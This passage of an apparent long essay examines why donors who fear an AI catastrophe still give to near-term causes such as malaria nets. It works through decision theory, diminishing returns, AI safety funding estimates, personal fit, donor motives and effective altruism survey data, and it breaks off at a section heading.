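Suppose a donor thinks a billion dollars of AI safety work could do anything from raising the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points to lowering it by 0.05. The donor can't say whether the work is good or bad for the average living person, so the donor sets those effects aside too. That leaves the children whom bed nets would save, so the donor should fund nets. Anyone who takes seriously the chance that safety work does harm may be in this position.

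If the donor is sure that AI work helps and thinks it would lower the risk by between 0.001 and 0.05 percentage points, the work would save between 80,000 and four million people alive today, in expectation, compared with about 182,000 saved by nets. AI work is better for nearly everyone, but nets are better for the children they protect, and the donor can't tell which would save more people. Bracketing therefore permits either choice. If the donor raised the lower estimate above 0.0023 points, AI work would be the better choice even without counting future people. Bracketing can justify a preference for nets only if the donor is unsure whether AI work raises or lowers the risk.

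Work for animals may benefit more from bracketing. A commenter on *Bracketing cluelessness*, the forum post that introduced the theory, says it would be hard to show that AI work beats the best animal charities once far-future effects are set aside. The commenter also warns that bracketing is more than ignoring whatever seems uncertain. A donor may have to set aside some effects that look favourable now, if they come about in a complex or unfamiliar enough way.

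### Problems with the theory

The version of bracketing that drops people one at a time, which Kollin and colleagues call bottom-up, can favour an option that is worse in total whatever happens. Suppose one option gives Ann 1 unit of benefit and gives 10 to either Ben or Carla, but nobody can predict which. The other gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Ben and Carla would get nothing under the first. The second always gives more in total, 20 units to 11. But nobody can tell which option is better for Ben or which is better for Carla, so the bottom-up version leaves them both out and favours the first option, which is better for Ann.

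Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a top-down version, in which the donor looks for the largest groups for which she can compare the options. Here that group is all three people, so she chooses the second option. In the malaria example, she chooses nets under both versions.

The top-down version still sometimes ranks three options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, because each comparison can set aside different people. Someone who followed such a ranking one step at a time could trade their way to something strictly worse than they started with. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by judging whole plans. They first exclude any plan that involves choosing an option that is clearly worse overall, then use bracketing only to choose among the rest.

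Many acts change who is born, so it is also unclear whom the theory should count as the same person across different options. Kollin and colleagues suggest applying the theory to regions of space and time instead of people. That makes it usable, but weakens the appeal of saying a donor decides for the sake of particular people who will clearly benefit. A more basic worry is that bracketing gives no weight to effects that hardly anyone believes are neutral. The donor in the malaria example doesn't think future generations will do equally well either way, but chooses as if they would.

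The theory has had few detailed public replies so far. DiGiovanni, one of its four authors, has argued separately that evidence about the future is too poor to show which acts are better for the world as a whole. In 2026 the forum post *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* invited critiques of that argument, which it said had met with little public response and "no definitive critique". One entry, *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), developed the version of the theory that Kollin and colleagues reject into a response centred on persons. Another response has been to stop comparing total outcomes and start from the reasons for and against particular acts. A donor then has a clear reason to save a child from malaria, but would still have to explain why the lives that AI threatens do not also provide a reason.

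For a donor who fears AI, the most awkward gap in bracketing may concern research. Kollin and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may fail to recommend gathering information even when doing so seems plainly worthwhile. A donor who sets AI work aside because its effects are unclear may also have to set aside the main benefit of studying whether it helps, which is better decisions about AI later on. Yet that uncertainty seems to be a strong reason to fund such studies.

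## Dividing money and work between causes

A donor can think that AI work does far more good than bed nets overall and still have reason to give the next dollar to nets. Earlier funders have usually paid for a cause's most promising projects already, so new money goes to the projects that remain. People deciding where to work face a similar question, but skills do not move between causes as easily as money.

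### The next dollar

In his 2021 newsletter, Todd supposed that cutting existential risk by a first percentage point might cost $10 billion, which would save lives about 20 times more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities. A second point might cost $100 billion or more, making it less than twice as cost-effective as those charities. His break-even was $234 billion per point, or $3,000 for each of 78 million lives. Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* again gives $3,000 as the cost of saving a child through charities that GiveWell has identified. At $5,500 a life, the first point would be about 44 times as cost-effective as nets, and even the second about 4.4 times.

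Suppose a third point cost $1 trillion. The three points together would save lives at an average of about $4,600 each, compared with $5,500 for nets. But the third point alone would cost $12,500 per life saved, and spending that trillion on nets would do more than twice as much good. Someone who looked only at the average would keep funding AI work long after the money would do more good elsewhere.

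Todd's best guess was that returns are logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in total spending reduces risk by the same amount. If that amount is one percentage point, reducing risk by another point at the current marginal rate would cost about 2.3 times everything spent so far. A field that has spent $3 billion could then save a life for about $86, and nets would not become cheaper per life saved until the field had spent about $190 billion. If each tenfold increase removes only a hundredth of a point, nets become cheaper once the field has spent $1.9 billion.

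Commenters on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, the 2022 post that estimated a cost per life for each cause, disagreed about the early part of this curve. One doubted that such a young field had any easy gains to start with, and was unsure whether its work so far, apart from recruiting and training people, had done more good than harm. Another had helped produce estimates that assumed logarithmic returns and found AI safety cheaper per life than GiveWell's charities, but that finding covered only about the first $3 billion.

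### The money in AI safety

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, gives rough figures for 13 funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
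| Nine others | about $62 million | about $338 million |

The total rises from about $570 million to $1.85 billion. It is approximate because some money passes through two funders and is counted twice, and two of the smaller funders have no figure for 2025. It also includes Coefficient Giving's whole $1 billion allocation for catastrophic risks, which covers more than AI.

Much more money may follow. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation (a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI), Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together have about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If they paid out a tenth each year, they would give about $37 billion annually, according to the technology news site TNW. A speaker in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* thought these were reasonable order-of-magnitude estimates.

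Only part of this would go to AI safety, since the OpenAI Foundation, for example, also funds work on curing diseases. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) uses a scenario model to estimate how much might reach the field. In the base case, annual funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, with a little over half coming from Anthropic's founders and the rest from the OpenAI Foundation. This total excludes donations from Anthropic's other employees. The model assumes that the field could responsibly use only $0.92 billion in 2028, so about $20 billion would accumulate unspent by 2032.

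If Chuzeville is right, the case for giving small sums elsewhere becomes much stronger from 2028, because AI safety would already have more money than the field could spend well. But funders already expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, twice what Chuzeville's model allows for 2028. Part of the gap comes from Chuzeville's narrower definition of AI safety. The rest suggests either that the field can absorb money faster than the model assumes or that funders are already paying for weaker projects.

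The new money is also far from certain. By November the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of the grants it said in June it was finalising, and the pledges by Anthropic's founders are not legally binding. In the model, the field cannot use the full annual flow until 2033, which is too late for anyone who expects a catastrophe before then. The coming money could therefore make a donation that trains people or starts an organisation in 2026 more valuable, even if it makes a general donation in 2028 less valuable.

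Some of the same fortunes will go to global health, where returns also fall. Coefficient Giving has already doubled the most it will pay for a year of healthy life. Returns may fall more slowly in global health than in AI safety, because a charity can buy the same nets for another district, while AI safety needs new ideas and people able to pursue them. One forum writer bet that accepting a cost of $10,000 per life saved, instead of $5,000, would create room for close to $50 billion a year. Another bet that donors would not find enough properly checked projects to spend that much on. If the first writer is right, that much funding would only halve the value of the next dollar for global health. If returns in AI safety are logarithmic, a tenfold increase in total spending would cut the value of the next dollar there to a tenth.

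More funding for AI safety therefore strengthens the argument for near-term giving but isn't decisive. A donor who accepts Todd's figure of $10 billion for the first point should still prefer AI work at today's level of spending. A donor who already doubted that AI work was tractable now has another reason to choose bed nets.

### Personal fit

A person who takes a job adds only the difference between their own work and what their replacement would have done. Suppose a typical year of AI safety work does twelve times as much good as a typical year of malaria research, the same ratio as the 2022 table gives for money. If a very good malaria biologist adds two typical years of malaria research each year, beyond what her replacement would have achieved, she would do more good by switching only if she could add more than a sixth of a typical year of AI safety work each year.

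That is a low bar, but the twelvefold ratio is probably too high. If the true ratio is two, she would have to add as much as a typical AI safety worker does, which few people could manage soon after leaving a field they had trained in for a decade.

One forum writer argued that nearly all longtermists who want to maximise their impact should work on AI, and expected few of them to be a poor fit. AI safety needs project managers, communicators and people with political influence as well as programmers, and the writer thought that even most longtermist biologists should switch. This is a fair answer to the objection that the field has room only for mathematicians, but a biologist who becomes an average project manager gives up the skills that made her hard to replace.

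Personal fit also matters much less for donations than for careers, because an AI safety organisation can use a biologist's dollar as easily as a programmer's. Fit can therefore justify ScienceMon's career in lung disease, but not the decision to give to global health.

### The price of an AI safety career

In 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania published an estimate of what one more AI safety researcher is worth. The student concluded that a newcomer would do as much good as someone who gave GiveWell's charities about $5.1 million a year. The main inputs were:

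- AI has a 0.75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.
- Each doubling of the field's total research removes 5 percent of that risk.
- The newcomer graduates in 2029 and works for 3.6 years before AGI arrives. After an adjustment for inexperience, this counts as 1.7 researcher-years out of about 15,000 for the whole field.
- Thirty percent of the newcomer's work would not have happened otherwise.
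- About 90 billion lives are at stake, most of them in the future.
- Saving a life through GiveWell's charities costs $4,000, or about $5,400 after allowing for the chance that AI either makes the help unnecessary or kills the child.

The student added a correction in May. The 0.75 percent was supposed to reflect the views of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, but one of its members pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25 percent. The student had also cited a January 2026 forecast that the group never made. The student had used an AI model to find sources and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. The post now only illustrates what a sceptic's assumptions imply.

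Raising the risk to 25 percent would multiply the result by about 33. Counting only the eight billion people alive today would reduce it from $5.1 million a year to about $450,000. Making both changes would give about $15 million a year. A donor who cares only about present people can therefore reach very different conclusions about the same career, depending mainly on p(doom).

The other inputs are no more certain. The student admitted that nobody had measured the 5 percent and described the 30 percent as a judgment call. As evidence for the 30 percent, the student cited growth of 80 percent a year in applications to a large training programme and 25 percent a year in the number of working researchers. Those figures could easily mean that more good applicants now compete for each post, which would make a newcomer easier to replace.

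Commenters were more worried that the estimate left out the harm safety work can do. If the work has a 60 percent chance of helping and a 40 percent chance of doing equal harm, the estimate falls from $450,000 a year to $90,000. The malaria biologist should then stay where she is if her research saves more than about twenty extra lives a year, instead of about a hundred.

### Working on AI and giving elsewhere

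Some people work on AI risk and give their money to other causes, like the AI safety editor who supports the Against Malaria Foundation. This makes sense if AI safety is short of capable people but has enough money. One longtermist who works on existential risk gave this reason for donating to charities for shrimp, other invertebrates and wild animals, which seemed to need the money more. This is consistent with Todd's estimate that all philanthropic funding for ending factory farming comes to about $400 million a year, less than a quarter of what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026.

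Another forum member builds tools for AI safety, puts the chance of AI doom at 5 to 10 percent, and gives to GiveWell's charities. They give three reasons, none of which depends on how well funded AI safety is: humility about their own judgment, moral uncertainty, and a belief that effective altruism should have a balanced set of priorities.

People who work in the field can also find it awkward to donate to it. In *Giving from the heart*, Ajeya Cotra writes that at Open Philanthropy she could influence far larger sums than she could ever give. The organisations she understood best already had plenty of money, and adding $15,000 to a $2.4 million grant did not excite her. Her friends ran many of them, so a donation felt like "lame self-dealing". For several years she entered a donor lottery, in which small donors pool their money and the winner decides where all of it goes.

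A small donor outside the field, aaboyles, reached a similar conclusion in *aaboyles's shortform*. They expected AI to cause an existential catastrophe within years but saw essentially no room for gifts of the size ordinary people can make.

*A case for donating to AI risk reduction* disputes this. Its writer worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, and listed four kinds of work that large funders leave open:

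- work that would lose independence or influence if most of its money came from a large funder;
- projects, events and career changes that large funders cannot find, assess or pay for in time;
- political campaigns and other causes for which the law limits the size of donations;
- areas that large funders have decided not to support.

The writer thought people who work on AI risk were especially well placed to fund such work, since they hear about opportunities early and can judge them better than most donors. This argument responds well to the claim that small gifts only replace money a foundation would have given anyway. It responds less well to Cotra's worry about paying her friends, because the contacts who provide good information also create conflicts of interest.

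Parts of the list are now out of date. Large funders have become quicker at making grants. According to Manifund, about 40 people, each with a budget of $400,000 or more, can now approve fast grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Of the four pooled funds the post suggested to donors, the Long-Term Future Fund announced in August 2026 that it was closing, although a successor accepts donations. Longview Philanthropy is closing a second, and Manifund does not list a third as open to donors.

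Small donors' independence from AI companies has become a stronger reason for them to give. If much of the new money comes from people who own shares in those companies, groups that criticise the companies will need donors who don't. Legal limits on donations to candidates also preserve a role for small donors, because a foundation can't simply give a candidate a million dollars. However, many newly rich AI employees could each give up to the limit.

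A donor persuaded by this still has to believe that the neglected work would reduce the risk enough to do more good than bed nets. The post deliberately omits the argument for that belief and is written for readers who already accept it.

### Dividing a budget among worldviews

*Worldview diversification* means dividing resources among several plausible moral and empirical outlooks instead of committing them all to the most plausible one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, set out the idea in 2016. Cotra later described Open Philanthropy as dividing its giving among three broad worldviews, one of them longtermist.

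Falling returns are one reason to divide a budget. Suppose a funder with a budget M gives x to AI work and the rest to nets, and that returns in both are logarithmic. The funder gives the AI outlook a probability c of being right. AI work has value a if that outlook is right, and nets have value b if the other one is. Expected value is then highest when

x / M = ca / (ca + (1 − c)b)

If the two outlooks are equally likely and a equals b, each cause gets half. If AI work is twelve times as valuable, it gets 92 percent. If returns did not diminish, the whole budget should go to the better cause.

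Coefficient Giving plans to spend about $1 billion on catastrophic risks in 2026 and another $1 billion on GiveWell's recommendations. Under this formula, an equal split makes sense only if the two causes have equal expected value before any money is spent. Another defence, based on worldview diversification, is that no neutral unit exists for comparing a longtermist's gains with those of someone who puts present people first.

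The forum writer who thought personal fit rarely mattered also objected to dividing a budget. They argued that a split makes sense only if the causes are about equally valuable or if returns fall fast enough to make them so. The writer thought neither condition held for AI, because no other cause has such large upsides and downsides. The formula partly supports this, since nets would get only 0.1 percent of the budget if AI had a thousand-to-one advantage and the probabilities were equal.

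But the thousand-to-one advantage comes from counting value as a longtermist does. A donor who doubts that way of counting cannot treat the ratio as a neutral measure of how much the causes differ in value. The objection therefore works against someone who accepts longtermism but funds other causes out of habit, and much less well against someone who is undecided about longtermism.

Individuals have less reason to divide their giving than foundations do. A gift of $5,000 to a field that receives $1.85 billion a year hardly changes the value of the next dollar, so diminishing returns do not justify splitting it. *A case for donating to AI risk reduction* compares giving with careers, where society should not put all its resources into one problem, but a person who took several part-time jobs in different causes would lose the benefits of specialising.

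However, a small donor may reasonably consider how everyone else's money is divided. Suppose a donor thinks effective altruists should spend 40 percent of their money on AI but now spend 60 percent. That donor should give only to other causes, even if they think AI deserves the largest share. Someone with a high p(doom) can consistently use this defence, but only if they base it on a view of how the total should be divided, not just on wanting their own giving to look balanced.

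### Motives that are not estimates

Some people choose near-term causes without believing that this does the most good. Their motive can still justify the choice if it remains a good reason once they admit how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Other motives only explain why they made the choice.

Cotra expects superintelligence within years and thinks making that transition go well is by far the most important priority. She and her husband still gave money to fight the Save Our Bacon Act, an addition to a US farm bill that would overturn state animal welfare laws such as California's ban on selling pork from pigs bred in crates too small for them. She considered the donation "extremely unlikely to be the highest impact use of that money". But she cared about effectiveness within the cause, and her advisers thought the donation perhaps 30 to 50 percent better than the next best option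 for farm animals.

Cotra gave because she hates factory farming and could not bear to refuse to help the animals when others were organising to defend them. This justifies the donation if people may spend some of their money on what moves them, as nearly everyone assumes when they buy presents or go on holiday. It does not show that the money did more good than it would have done in AI safety, and she does not claim that it did. The loss to AI safety is also smaller than it looks if she would otherwise have left the money unspent.

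A second motive was Cotra's fear that she and her husband would die with the money unspent, though she did not fully endorse this feeling. The day after the donation, she heard other longtermists worry that new billionaires would spend their fortunes on global health and animals instead of saving them for the period when superintelligence arrives. Like ScienceMon's argument for giving now, the fear of dying with money unspent does not favour any particular cause.

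#### Promises

A promise is a reason to keep giving, but it often leaves the choice of cause open. Cotra took the Giving What We Can pledge at twenty, and recalls that it was then about helping the world's poorest people. The organisation later broadened it to other causes. Someone who promised to help the poorest can reasonably feel bound to do so, but someone who took the broader pledge could keep it by funding AI safety.

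Some donors promised their money before they worried about AI. Todd recalls that early findings on health charities led many people at 80,000 Hours to start giving at least 10 percent of their incomes to such charities. In 2016 the organisation decided that AI was probably the next great transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Donors who keep giving as before after such a change of view may just not have reconsidered their donations. But if a charity has hired staff because a donor promised several years of support, withdrawing would harm people who relied on the promise.

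#### Morale

Giving to a cause with visible results may help people keep working on a problem where they rarely see any. One of Cotra's readers told her that doing what makes her happy "keeps you in the game". This effect could easily justify the gift. By the student's formula, with a 10 percent risk and only present people counted, a newcomer's year in AI safety is worth about $6 million in donations to GiveWell's charities, or $24,000 per working day. If a dollar spent on AI safety does twelve times as much good as one spent on nets, moving $1,000 to nets gives up the equivalent of $11,000 in donations to nets. The move would still do more good overall if it preserved half a day's work.

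This is a strong justification for a small gift, even if both estimates are very rough, but a weak one for giving everything to nets. *A case for donating to AI risk reduction* recommends asking how large a donation the donor's morale needs and giving the rest to AI work. The argument also applies only to people whose jobs reduce the risk. An accountant who fears AI and gives to malaria prevention to feel better has an understandable motive, but feeling better does nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

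#### The movement's credibility

Donations to malaria or animal charities can show outsiders that people who worry about AI care about others in general. Effective altruists take outsiders' impressions seriously. When a forum user compared delaying extinction by one day with donating to GiveWell's charities, a commenter recommended deleting the post, fearing that presenting health charities as trivial would insult people who work on poverty and make enemies for the movement. The user changed the title.

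Gaining credibility can justify a donation only if other people hear about it and it changes what they think. This reason is stronger for a foundation, whose spending people notice, than for one donor among thousands. It may also fail if donors are too open about giving to improve their image, because the gift is then poor evidence that they care about malaria.

Coefficient Giving makes grants and also invests in some AI and biosecurity companies. In October 2026 it said that by default it would give its shares in these companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep its funding of AI policy independent of any financial interest in the companies that policy would affect. The Against Malaria Foundation says that Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, although the value of the shares is uncertain. An organisation that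 fears AI therefore has a sound practical reason to support malaria prevention, without claiming that nets do more good than AI safety work.

#### Separate compartments

Some donors may never consider AI risk and their giving together. They might discuss p(doom) with friends while making monthly payments to a malaria charity, without asking how a catastrophe would affect that choice. This can explain why someone who expects a catastrophe funds near-term causes, but it can't justify the decision, because the donor hasn't considered the question.

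aaboyles did ask the question. They once favoured charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation. Once they expected a catastrophe so soon, they decided that nets were a bad investment. They did not move to AI safety, where they doubted that even the large funders' projects would succeed, but to whatever could improve people's well-being fastest.

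## How common the combination is

Counting the people who expect an AI catastrophe but put near-term causes first would require a survey that recorded each person's p(doom), where their money or working time goes, and why. No published survey seems to record all three, though a few come close.

In February 2026, 59 of the people surveyed at a gathering agreed to share their answers to questions about existential risk, AI timelines and how to allocate resources. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and the mean was 34 percent. Their views on allocation don't show what they do with their own money, and answers from 59 people at one event are weak evidence about anyone else. A 2023 census of LessWrong, an online forum where AI is discussed a lot, drew 558 responses. It included questions about the probability of a global catastrophe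 and how much people had given to charity in the past year (the median was $100), but the question about giving didn't cover which charities received the money.

Even a survey with the right questions would have to define doom carefully. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a set of forum polls from December 2025, about 80 percent of 21 respondents did not consider disempowerment to be doom. Someone who gives a 25 percent chance of "extinction or disempowerment" may assign most of that 25 percent to outcomes in which people survive.

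The best available evidence comes from surveys of effective altruists about which causes they prioritise. These measure support for work on AI risk, which is related to p(doom) but not the same.

### Rating both causes highly

Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises about 1,850 responses on cause prioritisation from the 2024 EA Survey. Respondents rated each cause on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority, and could give several causes the same rating.

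| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |

About 30 percent of respondents rated AI risks below near-top, and about 30 percent did the same for global health. Even if nobody rated both causes that low, the two groups would make up only about 60 percent of respondents, so at least about 40 percent rated both near-top or higher. If the two ratings were unrelated, that share would be about 49 percent. The actual share is probably somewhat lower, because the respondents most involved in the movement rate AI higher and global health lower than the others do.

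This overlap doesn't show how many people expect a catastrophe. Someone with a p(doom) of 1 percent might still call AI a top priority because so much is at stake. The question is about where resources should go, so someone with a p(doom) of 99 percent who thinks money can't change the outcome should rate AI low. That person may well give everything to malaria nets, but in the results would look the same as someone who thinks AI is harmless. The 40 percent is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the combination. If half of that 40 percent had a p(doom) above 10 percent, and half of those gave mainly to near-term causes, they would make up 10 percent of respondents, but nobody has measured either proportion.

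An earlier analysis is more informative about people who rate the two kinds of cause equally. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, examined which causes received each person's highest rating in roughly 3,000 responses from 2022. They counted AI, biosecurity, nuclear risk and other existential risks as longtermist, and global poverty and mental health as neartermist. Thirty-eight percent of respondents gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, 21 percent only to neartermist ones, and 26 percent to at least one of each. The remaining 16 percent gave it only to causes outside both groups, such as animal welfare. The 26 percent includes everyone who gave both AI risk and global poverty their highest rating, but also people who paired, say, biosecurity with mental health. At most about a quarter of respondents therefore rated AI and poverty equally highest.

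Fewer people choose a near-term cause once they have to pick one. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, respondents rated specific causes and then chose a single broad one. Of those who had called AI risk a top priority, 85 percent chose the long-term future and catastrophic risks. The other 15 percent included people who chose movement building as well as any who preferred poverty or animals. Among those who had called global poverty a top priority, 87 percent chose global poverty. Having more than one top priority was also fairly unusual. Of the 1,687 people who named any, 278 named two or more.

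### Dividing the movement's resources

In the 2024 survey, respondents also said how they would divide the movement's resources. On average, they gave about 37 percent to near-term causes that help people, 35 percent to longtermist causes (including global catastrophic risks), 24 percent to near-term causes that help animals and 10 percent to everything else. These published averages add up to 106 percent, so at least one of them can't cover the same respondents as the rest. The rough balance between global health and causes like AI holds whichever figure is wrong.

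In a smaller survey of about 600 people in the winter of 2023–24, the shares do add up to 100 percent. Elsey and Moss report that the average respondent gave 29.7 percent to global health and development, 23.2 percent to AI risks, 18.7 percent to farmed animals, 16 percent to other existential risks, 5.1 percent to wild animals and 7.3 percent to other causes. Their statistical model implies that at most around 10 percent of people would give nothing to AI and a similar share would give nothing to global health, so at least 80 percent want the movement to fund both.

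Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 effective altruism leaders at a 2024 meeting of organisations that coordinate and build the community. They would give 45.2 percent of the money to longtermist causes and 46.4 percent to near-term ones, with the near-term share split about equally between animals and people. Individual answers ranged from about 5 to 45 percent for AI and from about 5 to 40 percent for global health.

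Wanting the movement to fund both causes is much less puzzling than fearing an AI catastrophe but giving only to malaria prevention, and it doesn't show where a person donates their own money.

#### Engagement

People more involved in effective altruism favour longtermist causes more. In 2024, highly engaged respondents would have given 38.9 percent to longtermist causes and 29.6 percent to near-term causes that help people, while less engaged respondents would have given 29.7 and 45.8 percent. The pattern was the same in 2022, when 47 percent of the highly engaged gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause and 13 percent only to a neartermist one, compared with 26 and 31 percent of the less engaged.

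Highly engaged people have presumably heard the case for AI risk many times, so those who still put global health first are more likely to have considered and rejected the case for switching. The 13 percent are a substantial minority, though some of them may think the risk is low.

A commenter on the 2022 results objected that engagement mostly measures whether someone works in the movement, so it misses people in ordinary jobs who give just as seriously. The survey's team replied that people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge also leaned more towards longtermist causes than those who had not. This is surprising because the pledge began as an effort to fight poverty. It suggests that ScienceMon, who has taken the pledge and gives to global health, is less typical of committed donors than one might assume.

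Another commenter pointed out that most of the money for community building goes to longtermist projects, so it recruits people who support them. Someone who replied agreed that scaling the results to offset this funding advantage would put near-term causes ahead almost everywhere, but doubted that money buys influence so directly. If recruitment explains part of the pattern, the survey figures partly reflect who has been persuaded to join.

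Near-term causes had more support in another survey. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on about 250 people who in 2024 spent more than five hours a week working on one of the movement's causes. They rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk. About 45 percent disagreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, and about 25 percent agreed.

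A member of Rethink Priorities disputed the result in the comments. In Rethink Priorities' own surveys, AI risk and biosecurity ranked highest among more than 500 employees of effective altruist organisations and more than 800 people doing direct work. The word "promising" may account for some of the difference, since people may use it for causes that are young or have room to grow, and can apply it to every cause. AE Studio, which ran the smaller survey, agreed that the larger samples and more precise questions about resources were a better guide to action. When a reader asked whether respondents saw AI safety as purely longtermist or expected a catastrophe soon, AE Studio answered that it could not tell from its questions.

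#### AI support and near-term shares

In the 2024 survey, respondents who rated AI higher gave longtermist causes almost twice as large a share as those who rated it lower, and gave smaller shares to near-term causes. This is some evidence that not many people combine strong concern about AI with a preference for near-term causes. If many did, those who rated AI highest might be expected to give near-term causes as much as anyone else.

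One reader wondered whether people with short AI timelines were counting AI safety as a near-term cause. The correlation suggests that most of them were not, and that people who rate AI highly but prefer near-term causes go against the general trend. It doesn't account for pessimists who would rate AI low because they think nothing can be done.

#### Climate change

Opinions on climate change are unusually divided. In 2024, 35 percent of respondents called it a top or near-top priority, while 38 percent would give it no resources or only some. Support was higher among less engaged respondents and among women and non-binary people. Mental health also received a low average rating, but Rethink Priorities found less disagreement about it, with two-thirds of respondents placing it in the middle of the scale.

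The climate ratings don't measure whether people who prioritise climate change also fear AI, and these people are hard to classify as neartermists. In 2019, 46 percent of those who called climate change a top priority chose the long-term future when they had to pick one broad cause. They may see climate work as a way of protecting future generations, so their disagreement with someone who works on AI would be about which danger is greater or easier to reduce.

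### Where people gave

Donations are better evidence than ratings because they show what people did. The last breakdown by charity, in Rethink Priorities' *Donations*, covers gifts made in 2019. The 2,056 people who took the survey reported giving about $10.7 million in total, but only 20.9 percent of them (about 430) named any charities they had supported.

| Type of charity | Share of these donors who gave to it | Total given |
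|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | 62% | $1.70 million |
| Animals | 27% | $0.65 million |
| Long-term future and AI | 18% | $0.42 million |
| Building the movement | 17% | $0.33 million |

Global poverty charities therefore received about four times as much as charities for the long-term future and AI. Yet respondents to the same survey rated global poverty and AI risk about equally, and 41 percent of respondents in 2019 had chosen the long-term future as the most important broad cause. If the 430 donors had the same priorities as the 2019 respondents, at least 23 percent of them favoured the long-term future but gave nothing to charities in that category.

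This is the strongest statistical sign that some people who put AI or similar risks first give their money elsewhere, but it has several weaknesses. Some of the 23 percent may have given to movement building, which many longtermists consider part of their cause. People who work on AI may contribute time instead of money. Donors to poverty charities may have been more willing to list them, in which case the 430 had different priorities from the rest. The totals are even less reliable than the shares, because 1.3 percent of all donors gave 60 percent of the $10.7 million.

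Rethink Priorities stopped collecting this information in 2020 to shorten the survey. One forum member, who had used the figures to answer critics who said effective altruism was all about AI, later complained that they were out of date. The figures are now seven years old, and funding for AI safety has grown a lot since. Because of large funders, individual habits are also a poor guide to where the movement's money goes. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, practises the combination itself, but does so by deliberately dividing its budget.

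### Which way people change causes

A donor can arrive at the combination in two ways. They may begin with global health, come to fear AI and keep giving as before, or they may begin with AI work, lose hope that it will succeed and switch to near-term causes. The 2019 survey suggests that the first route was much more common, at least then.

Rethink Priorities found that 42 percent of the 1,944 people who answered the question had changed their main cause since joining the movement. Of those who changed, 57 percent had moved away from global poverty and 11 percent from climate change, while more than half had moved towards the long-term future.

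Few people moved from AI to global poverty. Of those who chose global poverty as their single cause in 2019, 84 percent had never changed cause. The other 16 percent are the most that could have switched from AI, and many of them must have come from other causes. Among those who chose the long-term future, 55 percent had changed cause.

A donor who had always supported malaria prevention and had recently become frightened of AI would count as someone who had not changed. The 84 percent may therefore include many people who hold the combination, as well as many who never worried about AI. The survey also missed anyone who had left the movement, and it took place before ChatGPT and the public debate about extinction. Since then, more people may well have turned to near-term causes out of despair about AI, as aaboyles did.

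### AI researchers

Outside effective altruism, AI researchers are the clearest case of people who take the danger seriously but work on something else. The median risk estimate of 5 or 10 percent that Jones cited comes from an AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at major AI conferences or in major journals. Most such researchers do not specialise in safety.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers thought the results were biased towards an alarmist view. It noted that Open Philanthropy and other effective altruism organisations had funded AI Impacts. Funding from people who worry about AI could affect which questions researchers ask or who chooses to reply, though it doesn't make the answers wrong. If people who worry about extinction were more likely to respond, the median for the whole field would be lower than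 the survey's.

These researchers work on AI itself, not on malaria or hens, so they are not neartermists in the sense used so far. Many may never have chosen between their work and safety. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* describes Vael Gates's interviews with almost 100 AI researchers about their views of AI safety. Only 39 percent had heard of AI alignment, and their answers about whether they would work on it were mixed. The interviews are several years old, and the share must be higher now. Still, they show that a person can assign a real probability to extinction without knowing that a field is devoted to preventing it.

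A survey that recorded both jobs and beliefs would help to separate ignorance from choice. One survey of 111 AI experts grouped them into safety researchers, other academics and people in industry, and recorded how familiar they were with safety research and why they were sceptical or concerned. But like AI Impacts' survey, it covered specialists, and it was not designed to find out why someone who fears AI would fund malaria nets.

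### The public and public figures

The combination may be most common among people who have never heard of effective altruism. Few ordinary donors give to organisations that work on AI risk, so almost anyone outside the movement who fears AI and gives to charity probably gives to something else. This group is large, but most of its members have presumably never compared AI risk with the causes they support, so they are a poor source of arguments for the combination.

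Rethink Priorities' Pulse project tracks what US adults think about effective giving and several causes. About 5,600 people took part between February and April 2025. Surveys like this can show whether people who worry about AI also support other causes. To learn whether those people had chosen between the causes, researchers would need to ask what they gave to each and whether they had considered giving to AI safety.

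A poll in which people rank AI below healthcare or the cost of living would not show how common the combination is. Respondents might rank AI low because they think a catastrophe is unlikely or far away, or because they want politicians to deal with problems they face now. Only the last reason is clearly compatible with a high p(doom).

Public statements by well-known people have a similar limitation. Someone who has worked on poverty or climate change for decades can sign a warning about extinction without giving a probability. Their career and signature show that they care about both problems, but not why they put one first.

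According to Rethink Priorities, the philosopher Peter Singer warned that making existential risk the public face of effective altruism could threaten the movement's chances of gaining broad support. Singer's arguments about duties to the world's poorest people helped to inspire the movement. His warning is a reason for the movement to keep promoting global health even if existential risk deserves more money. This applies even if AI is dangerous, but it doesn't show which cause an individual donor should fund.

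### The reasons people state

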